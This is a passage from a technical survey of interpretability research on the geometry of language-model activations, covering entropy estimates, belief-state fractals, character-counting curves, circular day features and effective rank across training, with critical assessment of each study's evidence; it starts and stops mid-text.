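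Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, an older language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. As a control, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every context. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary probe and the online code length in thousands of bits. Sending the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 thousand bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
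|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 1.7 times as long. The probe has to learn each word's random tag separately, whereas many words with the same real tag share a pattern in their activations. Each random tag depends only on the word, so the increase in their code length in higher layers also suggests that a word's identity becomes harder to read there.

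The explicit code gave similar results, and the code lengths were stable across ten probe settings. But those probes were all small MLPs, so a very different kind of probe could rank the layers differently. Papers such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still use the method.

### Estimates that turn activations into bits

Other researchers have returned to estimating the entropy of activations by making them discrete. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, train a network that converts each activation into a long list of zeros and ones and then reconstructs the activation from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises high entropy and correlations between bits. The estimated entropy is a sum with one term per bit, based on how often that bit is 1. (As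 printed, the formula leaves out the part of each bit's entropy that comes from the zeros, which may be a misprint.)

Cho and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.2-1B with 262,144 texts, at token positions from 1 to 1,024. In each layer, the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it was higher and levelled off later. They conclude that each layer has a fixed capacity and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it.

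The estimates reach several hundred bits, but the entropy of a sample of 262,144 (2^18) can't exceed 18 bits. The higher figures are estimates for text in general, and they assume that the bits are independent. Training only discourages correlations between pairs of bits, which doesn't guarantee independence. For example, ten fair coin flips can be grouped in 1,023 ways, and if one bit per group records whether the group contains an odd number of heads, no two bits are correlated. The entropies of these bits add up to 1,023 bits, but the flips contain only 10.

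An error this large is unlikely, because training also pushes the sum down. Cho and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with known entropy and got accurate estimates. But the data consisted of independent components, so this check doesn't test the assumption.

Taken literally, the levelling off also conflicts with the theorem. Longer texts have more entropy, and if each last-token activation identifies its text, the entropy of the activations must keep rising too. The most likely explanation is the limited resolution of the binary code. An early token may shift a later activation too little to change its code, just as many tanh outputs fall into one bin. In a related test, activations reconstructed from their binary codes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.68 to 0.82 with the originals.

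The plateau may still indicate that distant tokens leave only small traces in any one activation. Repeating the measurement with increasingly accurate reconstruction could show whether the plateau reflects the model's capacity or the autoencoder's. If the plateau kept moving to later positions, it would mostly reflect the autoencoder's.

Cho and colleagues also gave the model zero to eight labelled examples of a sentiment task before each question. With more examples, accuracy rose and the estimated entropy of the last token's activation fell. They conclude that the examples help by removing irrelevant information. But clustering could also explain the lower entropy, as in the dispute over the information bottleneck. If the activations gather around one point for "positive" and another for "negative", fewer bits are enough to reconstruct them roughly, even if small differences still identify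 every prompt. A description-length probe could test whether the question's wording had become harder to read from the activations.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) introduces a different entropy estimator, soft entropy, and analyses models with up to 12 billion parameters. The aim is to compare how models organise information during training and across model sizes, and an estimate at limited resolution can be useful for this. But a lower entropy in one model would not show that it had kept less of the text, because its activations might only be closer together relative to the estimator's resolution.

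## Specific shapes: belief states and counting curves

Matrix entropy, intrinsic dimension and mutual information each reduce a set of activations to one number. Other studies describe how the individual activations are arranged. The most convincing studies either derive the arrangement from theory before examining the model, or move an activation within the arrangement and check whether the output changes as expected.

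### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on tokens from artificial sources whose rules they knew exactly. Each source is a hidden Markov process. It has a few possible states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. The transformer receives only the tokens, not the states.

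One of their examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. In state Zero, the source emits 0 and moves to One. In One, it emits 1 and moves to Random. In Random, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to Zero.

Suppose an observer knows these rules but not where in the cycle the source is. The observer's belief state is a list of three probabilities, one per state. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state j:

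b′(j) = Σ b(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

The sum runs over the old states i. P(x, j | i) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to j, and P(x) is the overall probability of x.

At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, the source was either in One (1/3 × 1) or in Random and emitted 1 (1/3 × 1/2). Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the source is now in Random and 1/3 that it is in Zero. If the next token is 0, the same calculation gives 1/2 for Zero and 1/2 for One.

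| Tokens seen | Belief (Zero, One, Random) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A perfect model would have an output entropy of 1 bit in all three cases, but the cases differ in what comes later.

Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the closer a point is to a corner, the more probable that state is. The three contexts in the table lie at the centre, at the midpoint of one side and at a corner. Shai and colleagues predicted that a trained transformer's activations would contain this arrangement, because predicting later text well requires distinguishing such contexts.

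### Testing the prediction

The main test used a three-state source called Mess3, which emits the tokens A, B and C. Its belief states form a fractal. Each token moves every point in the triangle of possible belief states into a smaller region, so a long series of tokens produces ever smaller, distorted copies of the same pattern.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression that maps each of the trained transformer's final activations, which have 64 entries, to the belief state for its context. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely. When they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data, the pattern still appeared in the other 80%. It was absent early in training and emerged gradually.

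In another control, they shuffled which context belonged to which belief state. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from just any high-dimensional data. Matrix entropy and intrinsic dimension can't detect this shuffling, as in the scrambling example for V-information, but the regression can, because it tests the position of each context.

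However, in Mess3 the belief state and the next-token probabilities determine each other. A model that predicts well has to represent those probabilities in its last layer, so finding the fractal there may show little more than that the model predicts well.

A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the belief states they read from the transformer. These closely matched the distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95, but the R² was only 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. The transformer therefore represents contexts differently even when their output entropy is the same.

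This result required joining the activations from all layers, because no single layer represented the belief states well. The theory doesn't specify a layer, which leaves some freedom in the test, and a longer vector makes a good fit easier. But the regression error fell as the model's predictions improved, which suggests the fit depends on what the model learned.

The experiments don't show how the transformer updates its beliefs or whether later layers use the positions that the regression finds. A transformer can also predict well without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the matching-bits task perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states.

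### Several sources at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources, each with a three-component belief vector. They encoded every combination of the sources' outputs as a single token, so nothing in the text marked the separate sources. Tracking the sources jointly would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each one separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10.

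They counted how many principal directions were needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. The theory predicted 135 for joint tracking and 10 for separate tracking, and the measured count was 11. Models with enough room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. A simple count of directions is good evidence here because the theory gave two very different values in advance.

The softmax may explain part of the result. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. In this experiment, the logits of a perfect predictor need at most 12 dimensions. The last layer could therefore look factored even if earlier layers tracked the sources jointly.

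A harder version replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate tracking lost useful information. The models still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and later used more dimensions when there was a lot of noise.

### How close this comes to natural text

Nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary language, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a known variable to text written by a language model. While Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but it had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

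Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on these documents. A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. The R² was 0.41 for a control model trained on text where the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions. Most of the fit therefore comes from information about the current direction, and a small part from information about how the directions follow one another.

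The model also seemed to arrange the eight directions on a ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, and the first two principal components showed the averages in the right order. But this could happen even if the model hadn't learned a ring. Just after a switch, the activations still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so the averages for neighbouring directions end up closer together.

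When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from this plot. Fitting a ring directly still explained 38% of the variance between the averages, and the true order fitted better than all 2,519 other possible orders. This is good evidence that the model learned the order, but the ring is a modest part of the geometry. An arbitrary order explains 29% on average, because eight averages can differ in seven dimensions and the fit uses two of them (2/7).

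In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave an ordinary pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a smooth curve. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

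They also tried to change the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by editing the last-layer activation. Moving it in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 made the spread far too wide, while moving it along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value. This shows that the curve matters for the output.

The logarithm of a normal distribution is a parabola, and averaging two parabolas of equal width gives a third with the same width, centred halfway between them. If the model's logits were exact parabolas, the straight path would have worked too, apart from the effects of normalisation. The result therefore doesn't show that beliefs about a mean have to lie on a curve.

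In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B on ordinary web text. Since the hidden states are unknown, Levinson grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a shape with four corners. The search produced 13 candidates, but three random groups of features also met the criteria.

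Such a shape can arise when several features cover different kinds of text, even if the model never represents a mixture of them. Levinson therefore tested whether position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of the random groups did.

This is weak evidence because only three of the groups were random. If five of the 16 groups passed by chance, all three random ones would still fail 29% of the time. It would also be fairer to compare against the best pair of features than the best single one, because a position in a triangle has two free coordinates.

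In the most promising candidate, the corners seemed to stand for third, first and second person. Steering the model towards a chosen corner scored 0.42, but one random group scored 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The strict test, in which positions are calculated beforehand, has so far worked only with artificial sources or planted variables.

### Counting characters along a curve

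Line breaking depends on a hidden variable that occurs in natural text and is easy to calculate. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines usually are, and whether the next word fits.

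Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve. It took six directions, rather than one, to capture 95% of their variance, even though a linear regression predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

The model stores the line width on a similar curve, at the newline tokens, and uses attention heads to compare the count with the width. A head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. In some heads, the matrices that produce these vectors rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is therefore highest when the line is almost full, and the head then attends to the previous newline.

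One such head responds similarly when 5 or 17 characters remain. Other heads turn the curves by different amounts, and their combined output distinguishes the two cases. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

Several interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that hold the character count, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. They also replaced the count in a line that already had 42 characters with the count from a shorter or longer line. This changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when they edited only the six main directions.

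They also used the mechanism to find inputs that would disrupt the model's predictions. Some of the counting heads use "@@" as a starting point, because these characters mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the sentence shifted these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted a newline prediction that originally had a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 character pairs they inserted, most had a moderate effect, and the few most disruptive pairs came mostly from code.

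### Why a bent curve works better

A model needs to distinguish 41 characters from 42 without using extremely long activations. If no vector may be longer than 1, then 150 counts spaced evenly on a straight line from −1 to 1 are only 0.013 apart. Normalisation would make this worse by reducing the line to two points.

We can instead place the counts on a circle, with 2.4° between neighbours. Neighbouring counts are then 0.042 apart. If we add a second circle in two further dimensions, with 12° between neighbours, and scale the four coordinates so that every vector still has length 1, the distance between neighbours rises to 0.151. The second circle alone would put counts that are 30 apart at the same point, but the first circle separates them.

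However, some distant counts become similar again. In this example, the cosine similarity falls to −0.10 for counts 15 apart and rises to 0.65 for counts 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rise and fall in Claude. They describe the curve as a compromise between using few directions and keeping the counts distinguishable.

A curve also lets the model compare counts with a fixed offset. A single matrix can turn the first circle by 12° and the second by 60°, which moves every count to the position of the count five higher. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, their product would keep growing as either increased, so it would not peak where the two nearly match.

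### Curves that come from the projection

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study in open models, without interventions. A linear probe predicted the character count with a maximum R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in GPT-2. Model size doesn't explain the differences in line-break prediction, since Pythia-410M correctly predicted 64% of line breaks and the larger GPT-2 XL only 20%. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more.

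In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations made one regular turn about every 155 positions, which T-Tech notes is close to the line width of 150. But every line in this experiment had the same width, so the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to about the same total, and the curve could represent either count.

The period could also come from the analysis. When activations change gradually along a sequence, their principal components tend to be waves, and the slowest waves span roughly the whole measured range. Even a random walk in many dimensions gives smooth waves of this kind. Repeating the analysis with only the first 100 positions of each line would be a simple check. If the period fell to about 100, the period would reflect the measured range.

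Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that methods such as principal component analysis pick out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation. Gurnee and colleagues produced rippled curves without a language model, by simulating points on a sphere that attract their neighbours and repel all others. Such a curve in a plot is therefore weak evidence on its own, and their case depends mainly on the interventions.

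### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for shapes by grouping similar features of sparse autoencoders. They found groups in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around a circle.

Engels and colleagues looked for features that can't be split into simpler ones. A location feature could be split into latitude and longitude if the two vary independently, and a dog breed feature could be split into one feature per breed, with only one active at a time. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on how poorly they split in either of these ways. The circles for days, months and years all ranked among the top 28.

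A search like this has many chances to find a pattern by luck, especially when researchers choose the clearest projection by eye. Seven days are unlikely to fall in the right order by luck in a single plot, since there are 360 possible circular orders, but the order is weak evidence that the model uses the circle. GPT-2 has the circles, yet it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as expected from guessing.

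Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solved 31 and 29 of these problems, so Engels and colleagues intervened on these two models. They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle holds nearly all the information about the day that the model needs. They also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle where activations don't normally occur, and Mistral's answers indicated that it uses the angle to determine the day.

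In these experiments, Engels and colleagues got the circle from a probe they had trained on the days. Intervening in layer 8 with the plane from their original search worked nearly as well, which supports the search too. However, they found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know why.

### Paths through a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it read short stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story so far for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Separately, they recorded the activation at the end of each sentence without asking anything. Linear probes predicted the ratings from these activations with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

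They then projected the ratings and the activations onto two low-dimensional maps. A story in which the hero falls into a hole and later rescues some trapped creatures traces a path from the positive region to the negative one and back. The distances between the six emotions on one map correlated with those on the other at 0.92.

This is limited evidence, because six emotions have only 15 distances between them. For six arbitrarily chosen concepts, which should have no common structure, the correlation was still 0.71 and the probes' error was only slightly higher, at 0.11. Both maps also come from the same stories, so if sad passages are often angry too, sadness and anger will be close on both maps even if the model represents them separately.

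Steering provides better evidence because it changes the activations while the story stays the same. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Across pairs of emotions, distance on the map of ratings predicted these side effects moderately well, with a correlation of 0.65.

But the steering directions came from the same kind of stories, so a direction for sadness may contain some anger from the passages used to find it. Building the directions from stories where sadness and anger occur separately would show whether the side effects come from how the model itself arranges emotions.

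## Effective rank during training, and whether it predicts ability

Most of the measurements so far describe finished models. Researchers can also track effective rank during training and check whether changes in geometry coincide with new abilities. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of open models. Their developers published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

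They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint, took the last token's activation at the last layer, and centred the activations. They then used the spectrum to calculate a decay exponent and the squared version of effective rank, which they call RankMe.

### The decay exponent

The decay exponent describes how quickly the spectrum falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. Li and colleagues found that the spectrum roughly follows a power law,

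λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th strongest direction and α is the decay exponent. If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. If α is 2, it has a hundredth. For 1,000 directions that follow the law exactly, the effective rank is about 180 when α is 1 and about 5 when α is 2.

Unlike the effective rank, the exponent doesn't depend on the number of directions. With 2,000 directions and an α of 1, the effective rank rises to 277. The exponent therefore helps when comparing models of different widths, but it is only informative if a power law fits the spectrum well.

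### Collapse, expansion and consolidation

During pretraining, the loss falls almost steadily, but effective rank changes direction twice, with the decay exponent moving the opposite way. Effective rank first collapses while the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) is still increasing. At this stage, OLMo-2 7B produces repetitive text that ignores the context. Effective rank then grows two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase, and falls again in the "compression-seeking" phase as variance concentrates in the strongest directions.

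They found this sequence in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. It also appeared in intermediate layers and with other datasets and text lengths. OLMo-2 7B may go through a further expansion and consolidation late in training, so the third phase isn't necessarily the last.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same drop, recovery and late fall in Pythia-1.4B, using a different measure of dimension on 96 documents. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on RankMe, though Li and colleagues had already studied this model. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) provide more independent evidence in *Logic Before Language*, because they trained their own models, which had 254 million parameters. Effective rank again rose and later fell, at different times in different layers.

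### Short phrases first, trivia later

Li and colleagues compared the phases with the Pythia models' abilities. They measured how closely each model follows short phrases from its training data by comparing it with an ∞-gram model, a lookup method. The ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, this ending was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the Pythia model and the ∞-gram model give to the answers.

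The score rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the consolidation. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, jumped at about the time memorisation levelled off, and most of the improvement came while effective rank was falling. Li and colleagues conclude that models first learn short-range statistics and later learn to combine information from longer contexts.

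Two simpler explanations could account for the jump. A TriviaQA answer counts only if all of it is right. If an answer has four tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 6% to 66%, so gradual improvement in individual predictions can produce a jump in the score. Trivia answers are also often rare names, so the late improvement may mean that models learn rare facts late, not that they have started to use longer contexts. Comparing questions with common and rare answers at each checkpoint would help to separate these explanations.

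Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89 depending on the model. As with the correlations across the layers of Pythia 410M, the data points are not independent, and any quantity that falls during most of training would also correlate with accuracy. SciQ accuracy improved while effective rank was rising too, so the improvement doesn't depend on a falling rank.

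### A toy model of the phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, in which the features are a linear function of the input and the unembedding matrix W turns them into logits. Let F be the matrix with one row of features per training example. Let A contain the errors, which are the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the correct token and minus 0 for the others. If the examples don't interfere with each other, gradient descent with learning rate η changes the two matrices as follows:

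dF/dt = −η A W, and dW/dt = −η Aᵀ F

It follows that FᵀF and WᵀW always change by the same amount. If they start out equal, they stay equal, so the features and the unembedding have the same principal directions and the same singular values. Each singular value then obeys

dσᵢ/dt = η gᵢ σᵢ

where gᵢ measures how well the remaining errors line up with direction i. Early in training, the errors on frequent tokens dominate, so the model learns those tokens first. Strong directions also grow by larger amounts than weak ones.

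This last property can't lower the effective rank by itself. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 10%, the gap between them widens, but their shares of the spectrum are still 0.8 and 0.2. For the rank to fall, gᵢ must also be larger for the stronger direction.

This seems to happen in the simulation, which has more tokens than feature dimensions and makes some tokens more frequent than others. The frequent tokens separate first. The features then spread out and the effective rank rises. When the rare tokens begin to separate, no unused dimensions are left, so the model reuses existing directions. The strongest direction now grows faster than the other, and the effective rank falls.

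The fall disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent, and when squared error replaced the usual loss. It also disappeared when the model had three feature dimensions for four tokens. Three are enough because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. These are good controls, but they only show what the fall requires in this toy model, and a transformer may differ.

The toy model also has no contexts of different lengths, so it can't explain why consolidation would coincide with learning to use longer contexts. It does predict that rare tokens become distinguishable in this phase, which fits the rare-name explanation of the TriviaQA jump.

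### Rank after pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the three stages of further training that turned the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B into Tülu 3.1. It rose during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model earns a reward if its answer passes an automatic check, such as whether a maths solution is correct.

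They link the expansion to lower robustness, based on a separate experiment with OLMo-2 1B. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints had lower loss on held-out conversations from that set, but their loss on a second set stopped improving or got slightly worse. They also separately fine-tuned each checkpoint on the second set and had another language model compare the two versions' answers. The version trained on the first set won 14% of comparisons for early checkpoints and 9% for late ones, which suggests that the choice of fine-tuning data matters more for late checkpoints.

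The late checkpoints had both higher effective rank and more pretraining, so either could be responsible. The experiment also compares models by their rank before fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether the expansion during fine-tuning makes a model less robust.

The evidence linking contraction to lower diversity comes from competition maths problems, scored by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than its predecessor at 16 attempts but worse at 256. To see how the ranking can reverse, suppose model A has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, while model B solves one of them half the time and never solves the other. Model B would score about 50% at both 16 and 256 attempts, while model A would rise from about 28% to 99%.

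Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. But their effective rank measures how activations differ between 15,000 web texts, whereas pass@k depends on how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes how much the answers vary but leaves the effective rank the same.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. The researchers gave two Qwen3 base models streams of letters from a hidden Markov source and asked for the next letter. The reward depended only on the letter's group, so several letters were equally good. Some runs included a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. With the penalty, the model's preferences among equally good letters returned to their original strength. Without it, the log-odds of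 those preferences grew ten- to twentyfold, and a tenfold increase turns a 60:40 preference into about 98:2. Effective rank fell in every run, with or without the penalty, so a falling rank doesn't imply this kind of lost variety.

They also compared three released Qwen models with their base versions. Post-training had lowered effective rank in the later half of the network by 12 to 19%, but linear probes could still read the source's belief states about as well as in the base versions. In small transformers, they shrank some directions to a tenth of their size and adjusted the readout to compensate, which changed the spectrum greatly without changing the model's decisions. The shrinking may still matter for later training, because a new readout took longer to learn when the directions it needed had less variance.

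### Rank across 108 models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) asked whether effective rank can predict which of many models performs best. They trained 108 OLMo-style models in six sizes, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. Each size has 18 variants that differ in batch size (the number of texts per training step), weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), learning rate or number of training tokens. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix W, using the unsquared version and expressing it as a percentage of its maximum.

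Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But models with almost the same loss could have very different effective ranks. The 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80%. The training settings explain much of this variation.

| Change in training | Effective rank of W | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
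| Stronger weight decay | rises | worse in the smallest models, often better in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | changes little | depends on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not 0 or 1% | rises | worse |
| More training tokens | rises | better |

Some poor models had a high rank because they had trained for few steps. With 8 billion tokens, a batch size of 512 gives about 7,600 training steps, compared with 122,000 for a batch size of 32. After so few steps, W may still resemble its random starting values, which spread evenly over directions. The effect of the number of training tokens is less clear, because the runs with more tokens also used larger batches.

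After Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for all the training settings, the correlation between rank and loss shrank to −0.13 in one table and −0.26 in another table of the same appendix. Effective rank therefore adds little to a prediction of loss once the settings are known. Rank could still affect the loss, because if batch size influences the loss partly by changing the rank, controlling for batch size removes that effect too. Among the largest models the correlation was still −0.48, but there were only 18 of them.

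Effective rank also didn't reliably predict how well models learned from fine-tuning on new data, or how much they forgot. It was more useful for predicting the effects of quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. Some of the smallest models with weak weight decay had a very low rank and performed well, but became much worse after rounding. Low rank may be the reason, or weak weight decay may have left some weights so large that the others were hard to round accurately.

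### Rank collapse and saturation

Small Pythia models get worse near the end of pretraining, a decline called saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, attribute this to a bottleneck at the output. If activations have d entries, a table of logits with one row per context and one column per token has rank at most d. The probabilities of real text may require a higher rank. Godey et al. found that models with fewer than 1,000 hidden dimensions tend to develop degenerate activations late in pretraining, and their performance suffers.

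Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether a narrow hidden layer is enough to cause saturation, using an OLMo model that matches Pythia-14M's configuration. The only difference in architecture is that Pythia's attention and MLP blocks work in parallel on the same input, while OLMo's MLP receives the result of attention. Near the end of Pythia-14M's training, its loss rose and the effective rank of W dropped sharply. OLMo-14M, which is equally narrow and was trained under the same conditions, had neither problem, so a narrow hidden layer can't be enough to cause saturation.

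Kulkarni and colleagues then trained OLMo-14M on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32. The effective rank of W gradually fell much lower, but the loss didn't rise. They conclude that low rank alone doesn't cause saturation, and that a sudden drop might matter more than a low value. They suspect Pythia's parallel attention is a cause, and also note that its W has a much larger top singular value.

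This second result is weaker than the first. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens. The low-rank OLMo model trained on less than 3% as many, so its training may have ended before saturation could begin. A stronger test would keep the small batches but train for much longer. The comparison also includes no case of saturation without a fall in rank, so low rank could still be one of several necessary conditions.

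### Weights and activations

The two main papers link better performance to opposite changes in rank, but both findings can be true because they measure different things. Li and colleagues associate better performance with a falling rank in activations over the course of training. Kulkarni and colleagues associate it with a higher rank in a weight matrix at the end of training, compared across different settings. Rank can fall as a model improves without predicting which trained models perform best. Kulkarni and colleagues also describe the earlier finding the wrong way round, linking low rank to memorisation and high rank to generalisation.

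Like Li and colleagues, Kulkarni and colleagues also measured last-token activations at the last layer. The effective rank of these activations was higher than that of W and varied much less with the training settings, and the two ranks were hardly related. Across all models, higher activation rank went with higher loss (correlation 0.77). The correlation fell to −0.01 after they removed linear effects of model size and token budget, and was −0.12 after they controlled for all training settings. When they used a fitted scaling law instead of these controls, the correlation was still 0.73, but such a small change suggests that the law removed little of the effect of size.

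The activation results therefore conflict only if we expect a number that tracks progress within one training run to rank finished models as well. Kulkarni and colleagues' results undermine the use of activation rank to choose between models, at least small ones, but they don't refute the three phases, which the study did not test.

### From correlation to cause

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational. This applies to the links between expansion and memorisation, between consolidation and question answering, and between post-training rank and robustness or diversity. They removed directions from finished models, but this can't show whether the phases help a model learn. Kulkarni and colleagues changed the training settings directly, so they have causal evidence that these settings affect rank, but not that rank affects performance.

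Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained one model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations before ordinary pretraining. In the later phase of training, its effective rank was lower than that of a standard model, and it scored 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the standard model. However, each condition had only one full run. The comparison also disadvantages the standard model, because they kept only tasks on which at least one model with such a preliminary stage reached 80%. The derivations could also have improved the model directly and lowered its rank as a side effect.

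A better experiment would change the rank and keep the data fixed. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) describes a suitable penalty, added to the loss, that changes how evenly activations spread over directions. A small batch gives an unreliable estimate of this spread, so the method combines each batch's covariance with one from a larger sample. Without this step, performance can drop by about 6%.

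Researchers could take a checkpoint from the end of the expansion and continue training three copies on the same data in the same order. The first copy would have a penalty that keeps the effective rank from falling, the second a penalty that lowers it further, and the third an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property. If TriviaQA accuracy still jumped in the first copy, consolidation would not be necessary for the jump. If the penalty hurt accuracy in the first copy but not in the third, this would be evidence that consolidation helps, especially if a different method of keeping the rank high had the same effect.

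The same approach could test whether the collapse in rank causes saturation. If a penalty kept the effective rank of W high throughout Pythia-14M's training and the loss still rose at the end, the collapse in rank would not be the cause of that rise.

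## From a measurement to a claim about computation

Papers often use a measurement of a layer's geometry to support a claim about what the layer does. The argument usually has three steps:

1. This layer has geometry G, such as a low matrix entropy.
2. G reflects what the layer computes.
3. The layer therefore computes C, such as a compressed summary of the text.

The measurement supports only the first step. The second step often goes unstated, and it does not hold in general, because the directions with the most variance do not always matter most to the output, and models that compute the same function can have different geometries.

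### Variance and use

In their study of effective rank during training, Li and colleagues also tested whether trained models depend on the strongest directions in their activations. They removed the top 10 or 50 principal directions, or kept only those, and measured accuracy on SciQ, where each question has four options and guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Without top 10 | Only top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 50 |
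|---|---|---|---|---|---|
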